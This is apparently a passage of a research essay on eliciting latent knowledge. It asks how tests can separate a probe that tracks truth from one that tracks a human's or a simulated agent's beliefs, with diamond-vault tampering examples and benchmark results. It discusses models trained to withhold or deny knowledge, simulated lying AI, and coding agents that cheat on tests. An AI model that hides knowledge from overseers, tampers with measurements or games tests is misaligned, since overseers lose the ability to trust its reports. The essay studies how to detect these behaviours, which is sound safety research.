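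In principle, a tester could turn the argument into contrast pairs. Take the claim "The first edition of *Word and Object* contains an even number of commas, and nobody ever knows that it does", and a second version that says "odd". If the model is nearly sure that nobody will ever count the commas, its truth feature should read about 0.5 for each claim. An informed human would have counted them and would reject both claims. The first, for example, is false if the number is odd, and also false if it is even, because this person knows that it is. The idealized-human candidate should therefore read close to 0 for both. CCS would have a lower loss for the human's answers because they are more confident.

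Wright discusses a simpler case, the claim that ideal conditions for inquiry will never exist. The claim is very likely true, but anyone judging it under ideal conditions would see that it was false. In a more elaborate version, which he attributes to Alvin Plantinga, defining truth as what people would believe under ideal conditions implies, after a few steps of logic, that conditions are already ideal. The general problem is that creating the conditions for judging a claim can change whether it is true.

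No published experiment appears to have tested a model's features with such claims. They can distinguish a feature that tracks truth from one that tracks what a human living in the world being judged would conclude, but not from one that tracks what a human observing our world from outside would conclude. An outside observer could count the commas without changing anything, so that last feature would give the same readings as a truth feature. The claims are also long and peculiar, so a small model might misjudge them for unrelated reasons.

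### Whether a model would represent an ideal human

Burns doubted that a model would keep track of Bill Gates's views on arbitrary questions, but tracking an ideal human's views could be useful. Although no such person has ever written anything, a good deal of text approximates what one would write. Encyclopedias, textbooks and the findings of public inquiries come from people who gathered evidence, had time to think and corrected one another. A feature that represents what careful investigation eventually concludes would help a model predict all of these texts. Further training could strengthen the feature if the people who rate the model's answers have time and good references, because they would give the highest ratings to answers that pass their checks.

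Whether this feature would be separate from truth depends on what the model knows. To work out what an ideal human would discover, a model would normally have to estimate the facts and then consider which of them a person could find out. The second step is extra work, and it is useful only when the human's conclusion would differ from the model's own estimate. But a model with little knowledge beyond its human sources could learn the human conclusion directly and have no separate truth feature. The human feature would then pass the invariance test, and there would be no better candidate to compare it with. Nobody has shown which description fits current models.

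A model might also represent the beliefs of the best-informed person in the text, who could be a zoologist in one conversation and a plumber in another. This feature is speaker-indexed, so the test can detect it, but not in every design. If every text states both Maria's and Tom's opinions, to control for testimony, and Maria is the zoologist, then she is the best-informed person whoever is speaking. The feature therefore stays fixed when the speaker changes.

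A tester can expose a feature that tracks an informed human's belief only by changing what the expert thinks about a well-known fact. Suppose a model gives "Bats are blind" a probability of 0.01, and then a zoologist who is right 90 per cent of the time says it is true. A truth feature should rise only to about 0.08, whereas a feature for the best-informed person's belief should rise nearly to 1.

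Truth and an ideal human's conclusion may also agree so often that the choice between them rarely matters. In the diamond example, a person with all the evidence would open the vault, look, and reach the correct conclusion, so the owner could rely on a feature that tracked that conclusion. This defence is good if the feature tracks a person with ideal evidence, time and reasoning and no bias, but poor if it tracks a diligent person who has read every report without access to the vault, since a good enough forgery would still fool that person.

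Wide agreement also makes a mistake hard to notice. If two features differ on one claim in a thousand, a random set of 500 claims has a 61 per cent chance of including none of the claims that separate them. The owner of a very capable model is likely to ask it about things people cannot work out for themselves, so the features could disagree much more often in use than in testing. To find the difference, a tester would have to choose claims according to what an informed human could discover, varying the available evidence rather than the speaker.

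### Believers that are not human

Questions that no human could answer would distinguish a truth feature from a feature for an ideal human's conclusions, if the model knew the answers. But the model might also represent some other believer that knows the answers and stays the same whoever is speaking. In a blog post about their experiments, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out that the agents a model simulates do not have to be human. For example, a superintelligent system with harmful goals would probably have a good model of a superintelligent system with the goals its developers wanted. The simulated system could know everything its simulator knows about physics or medicine. A feature for the simulated system's beliefs would not change when Alice replaced Tom, and its output would be as confident as a truth feature's on questions that no human could answer.

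Their other example is an agent almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. Farquhar and colleagues note that imagining a world in which one is mistaken is an important part of reasoning, so the example is less contrived than it seems. If a model simulated such an agent for every claim it processed, the agent would always hold the opposite view, and a feature for its beliefs would be the truth feature reversed. A few settled claims would be enough to show which end of the feature means "true". It would be more dangerous if the model simulated this agent only for claims that were difficult for it. The feature would then match the truth on everything people can check and be reversed on the rest, whoever was speaking.

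Known answers help tell believers apart only if the believers disagree about them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people may have too few trusted labels to do this, even if they only want to predict the world correctly and not to find out what the model itself believes.

The evidence for features of this kind is still weak. The same researchers looked for cases where CCS clearly found another entity's beliefs, using a set of claims that implied a political stance associated with mistaken views. They got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Chinchilla, the model they mostly used, may not have been capable enough to detect the pattern, and they also thought a bug in their code was moderately likely. Most of them still gave their hypothesis a 90 to 95 per cent chance of being correct, and one gave it 75 per cent. These estimates are about what more capable models will represent, and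 the failed experiment gives them little support.

A model might also store its own knowledge differently from its knowledge of what other agents believe. Farquhar and colleagues considered this moderately plausible, but less so if a language model consists only of simulated characters. They looked for a property that would distinguish an agent's own knowledge from that of a well-informed simulated agent, but found none. They said they would substantially change their minds about label-free methods if someone showed how the two kinds of knowledge differ inside a model. Showing this would require examining how the model computes and uses each feature, because both features can give identical readings for every speaker.

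## Changing the evidence instead of the speaker

A feature that tracks truth and one that tracks what people would believe, given what they can observe, may give the same reading for every speaker. A second test tries to distinguish them by keeping the speakers the same and changing either the facts or the evidence. In a hidden world change, the facts change but everything people can observe stays the same, so only the truth feature's reading should change. In an evidence change, what people can observe changes but the facts do not, so only the belief feature's reading should change.

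In its discussion of the contest entries, the Alignment Research Center compares two worlds with identical camera footage of a diamond in a vault. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answer for both worlds, but the direct translator's answer changes. The table adds an evidence change and a human who can inspect the room. Its readings for the claim "The diamond is on its pedestal" are invented.

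| Situation | Truth | Human who sees only the footage | Human who can inspect the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes footage of it | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The diamond is safe but a hacker fakes footage of an empty pedestal | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The prompt has to include the reason the footage shows an empty pedestal. If it included only the footage, the model's estimate of truth should fall, because footage is evidence just as testimony is.

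A feature can also change between two worlds with the same footage without tracking the truth. The reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed would often give different answers for the two worlds. The tester therefore needs many pairs of worlds, and should check that the reading falls when the diamond is gone, not just that it changes.

The evidence can also change gradually. In another example from the Alignment Research Center, a robber blocks the camera's view by raising a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, and so on, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses it. The theft is nearly the same each time, so a truth feature should hardly change between the ninth attempt and the tenth. A feature for the belief of someone watching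 the footage should jump from "gone" to "safe". The Center rejected a training method based on this idea, partly because a model's activations may not change smoothly when the world does. That is less of a problem for a tester who writes the series and knows that the diamond is missing in every attempt.

### Why a better-informed human is harder to separate from truth

In the table, the human who can inspect the room has the same readings as truth. Intermediate cases lie between this person and the one who sees only the footage. Suppose the model thinks a human would uncover a hidden theft with probability $a$, and would otherwise remain 95 per cent sure that the diamond was safe. After the theft, its estimate of that human's confidence is

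$$0.05a + 0.95(1-a) = 0.95 - 0.9a,$$

which exceeds the truth reading by $0.9(1-a)$. The gap is 0.9 for someone who never uncovers a theft, 0.09 for someone who uncovers nine in ten, and zero for someone who uncovers them all. If wording moves each comparison by about 0.1, a tester needs about 11 pairs of worlds for a gap of 0.09 to be three times its standard error. For someone who uncovers 99 per cent of thefts, the gap is 0.009 and the number of pairs is about 1,100. Even a clear gap could be misleading, because a reading of 0.14 after the theft might also come from a truth feature in a model that is not quite sure the theft happened.

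Christiano and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they looked for training data that would favour the direct translator. They first considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what had really happened. The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws while an observer thinks of only three others. A reporter that simulates the observer would then get the label wrong, but one that simulates a human who checks all hundred flaws would get it right. This second reporter would fail only on attacks that depend on something no human knows, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors.

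Their next proposal was to use AI assistants to teach people about such effects. The rival reporter then simulates a human with the best understanding those assistants could provide for a similar amount of computation. It matches every label in the training data but still misses an attack that depends on anything beyond that understanding. Whenever the people who supply the labels learn more, the rival reporter becomes one that simulates those better-informed people.

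Christiano and colleagues also considered having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. Such a model might have no part corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and it is then unclear how anybody could use it to answer the owner's question. An idealized human who matches the predictor may therefore lack the concepts used in the question.

Developers might strengthen the idealized-human feature on purpose. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and including that quality in the model's input, so that developers can later ask for answers that would satisfy an "ideal" evaluator. This training would encourage the model to represent what such an evaluator would conclude.

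### Telling the model something the human does not know

For a change to be hidden, the model must receive information about it that the human does not. If the tester writes "A thief has taken the diamond and faked the footage" in the prompt, anyone who reads the prompt also learns of the theft, so a feature that tracks what a reader would conclude falls along with the truth feature. The theft is hidden only from people inside the story, such as a guard who watches the monitor.

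Tests for guards of this kind already exist in psychology-style stories. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) uses one in which Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue, then drives out of sight of it. Her belief about the truck goes out of date in some versions and is updated in others. A parallel set replaces her belief with a photograph, and a control set describes only the world. The paper attributes the models' success to general mechanisms for detecting divergence rather than ones specific to minds. A feature that changes when a photograph goes out of date might therefore be detecting the mismatch between the photograph and the world. The control stories can reveal this because they contain no belief or photograph that could differ from the world.

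Adding a single sentence to a story can change a character's evidence. In the stories in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), two characters each change the state of an object, and an added sentence may state whether one can see the other. When that sentence is included, the model forms an internal marker for who can see whom and uses it to retrieve information about the observed character and update the observer's beliefs. Adding the sentence should therefore change a feature that tracks the observer's belief but not one that tracks truth.

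If a feature doesn't change, the model may also have failed to track the events in the story. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes 192 control passages that can check for this. They are identical to its false-belief stories except that the last sentence is about the character who moved the object. That character knows where the object is, so a model that has tracked the events should give the object's final location a higher probability than its first.

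To hide a fact from readers as well, the tester can put it in the model's weights. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A tester could train a model on records of a theft and then give it a prompt that describes only the footage. The tester wouldn't need to train the model to deny what it knows, and doing so might complicate the result.

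Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built models that find security flaws in code but withhold them when the overseer appears not to know the answer. The training aimed to preserve the models' ability to find flaws, so that they would have information the overseer lacked. This setting would suit an evidence change, though no published experiment appears to have used it that way. The tester would keep the code fixed, change the prompt's description of what the overseer knows, and check whether a candidate feature's reading for "This code has a flaw" stays the same.

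Models also get some answers right through skill. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task in which a writer's gender must be predicted from text. Five human annotators were right on 60 per cent of test examples. The model reached 80 per cent with a method that uses no labels, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. The annotators could not have matched it by reading the same text more carefully. But the researchers could score the task only because somebody had recorded the writers' genders, and a human with access to all the records could look them up.

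Hidden facts raise this problem in general, because if the tester can check the answer, so can an idealized human with the same records. A program could avoid this by choosing a fact at random, training the model on it and deleting every other record. The truth feature should then be confident while the idealized human stays at 0.5, as long as the human cannot question the model or examine its weights. But the tester could no longer check whether the confident answer was right.

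### Experiments on measurement tampering

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned the diamond example into an experiment. Measurement tampering means manipulating several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. Each example in their diamond data set is a short program in which a list called "vault" starts with a diamond in it. One piece of code represents a protector and another a robber. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of anything in the vault, and a printout of its contents.

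A real positive is a program in which the diamond is still there and all three measurements indicate that it is. In a fake positive, the measurements are the same but the diamond is gone. For instance, the robber removes it, the protector leaves behind a rock that is just as hard, and altered code fakes the shine and the printout. The two cases differ by a change in the world that is hidden from a person who sees only the measurements.

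The researchers trained a small model, CodeGen 350M, to predict the measurements. They used 5,000 trusted examples, which contained no tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10 per cent of which were fake positives not marked as such. In the most accurate method, they trained a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagreed, because disagreement is a sign of failed tampering. On examples in which all the measurements looked good, this probe ranked real positives above fake ones with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, trained to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, reached 0.91. A method that retrained the model without showing it the overall result for untrusted positives reached 0.89.

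They repeated the experiment with three other kinds of data and larger models.

| Data set | Hidden fact | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still there | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Several methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Whether a fictional AI makes its target profit | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Probes beat the baselines but fell well short of a labelled probe |
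| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three properties of an edited version | Some probes beat the baselines, by less |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | The results of 5 to 10 test cases | No method beat the simplest baselines |

Even the diamond results don't show that a probe found a truth feature. Roger and colleagues left out of the evaluation the cases in which the diamond was safe but somebody had interfered in a way that would have faked at least one measurement anyway. These cases made up half of the data they generated. A diamond detector and a tampering detector both help to discourage tampering, so they didn't need to tell the two apart for their purpose. But the evidence test depends on these cases, because a truth feature should indicate that the diamond is safe and a tampering detector should indicate tampering. The model's input also included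 the full program, from which a patient programmer could have worked out where the diamond was. The experiment therefore separates truth from what somebody would believe after seeing only the three measurements, but not from what somebody would believe after reading the code.

The researchers used trained predictors because they expected that asking a model directly would elicit "humans think there is a diamond". Human-written text contains no answers that required superhuman understanding, so a model trained on it is unlikely to give one.

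Later work has more realistic examples but no reliable detector. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described the aim as distinguishing predictions that the diamond will remain from predictions that it will only appear to remain. The hope is that the two have different internal causes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors of such differences on models like the ones that make mistakes for Bob. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

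In 2023, researchers or GPT-4 wrote the tampering. *EvilGenie* (2025) collects programs that AI agents write when they have a chance to cheat on a coding problem. It sorts them into those that pass every test, those that pass the visible tests but fail at least one held-out test, and those that fail a visible test. The second group resembles the fake positives, although some of its programs may contain honest mistakes. The benchmark looks for cheating with the held-out tests, a check for edited test files and a language model as judge. Its programs could also be used for probes, with the visible tests as the evidence available to a human, while an idealized human would also run the held-out tests.

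### Questions that no human can answer

Burns's 2022 proposal does not require staging a theft. Suppose a future model has just two truth-like features, one for what a human would say and one for what the model believes. On a question that only a superhuman model can answer, the human feature should be near 50/50 because the human doesn't know, while the model's belief feature should be confidently true or false. This difference gives the tester the one bit of information needed to tell the features apart, even without knowing the answer to the question.

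One early objection was that a simulated human may be confidently wrong. This is most likely when people think they have all the relevant information but have been deceived, as with the faked footage. Burns replied that the tester can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. That is a good answer for an ordinary human, but it requires care. The people who guessed writers' genders gave perfectly consistent labels yet were wrong 40 per cent of the time, so consistent answers do not show knowledge. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that simple label-free methods may fail where people's wrong beliefs are consistent and prominent.

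The reply does not work for an idealized human, who may be confidently right. If nobody has done a long calculation, an ordinary person has no idea of the result, but someone with unlimited time who makes no slips would get it. Only the last row of this table, which again uses invented readings, distinguishes the idealized human's beliefs from the truth.

| Question | Ordinary human | Idealized informed human | Truth |
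|---|---|---|---|
| A true result of a long calculation that nobody has done | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Whether the diamond is safe after a hidden theft | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A true fact that left no trace outside the model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

The tester therefore needs questions that the model can answer but experts could not, even with ample evidence and time. Questions that are only hard for today's experts do not meet this requirement.

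It is also hard to read uncertainty from a probe. A raw score of zero means "don't know" only if settled true and false claims score on opposite sides of zero. In the test with political value judgements, Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods were overconfident and that some had learned to distinguish those texts from the maths problems, so their scores partly reflected where a text came from. A human-belief feature might also fail to score near the middle when the human has no opinion. A feature that is always confident passes Burns's test even if it has nothing to do with truth, which is a reason to combine the test with hidden world changes whose direction is known.

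Burns also considered a third feature, for what a misaligned AI system would say, which could be as confident as the model's own belief on superhuman questions. He suggested that a deliberate liar has to keep track of its lies. If so, the activations involved in simulating the liar should be better than those behind the model's own belief at predicting where the two features disagree. This test would not expose a simulated system that was sincerely mistaken, since it would have no lies to track.

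### Expected results for each candidate

The table gives the ideal result for the claim that the diamond is on its pedestal. In the speaker change, Tom, who holds the opposite view, replaces Maria, and the total evidence stays the same. In the hidden world change, a thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage. In the evidence change, the diamond is safe but the footage shows an empty pedestal. In every case, the model correctly represents what happened.

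| Candidate | Speaker change | Hidden world change | Evidence change | Not separated from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's belief | Moves | Stays | Moves if the speaker sees the footage | None of the others |
| Popular opinion | Stays | Stays | Moves if the public sees the footage | Human who sees only the footage, if the public sees it too |
| Human who sees only the footage | Stays | Stays | Moves | Popular opinion, if the public sees the footage |
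| Tampering detector | Stays | Moves | Moves | None of the others |
| Idealized human who can inspect the room | Stays | Moves | Stays | Truth and a simulated all-knowing AI |
| Simulated all-knowing AI | Stays | Moves | Stays | Truth and the idealized human |
| Truth | Stays | Moves | Stays | The idealized human and the simulated AI |

A well-known myth can distinguish a feature that tracks popular opinion from one that tracks what a careful person who sees the same footage would believe. A fact that no investigation could recover can distinguish a feature that tracks the idealized human's beliefs from one that tracks truth, but it can't rule out a feature that tracks the beliefs of a simulated AI that knows everything the model knows.
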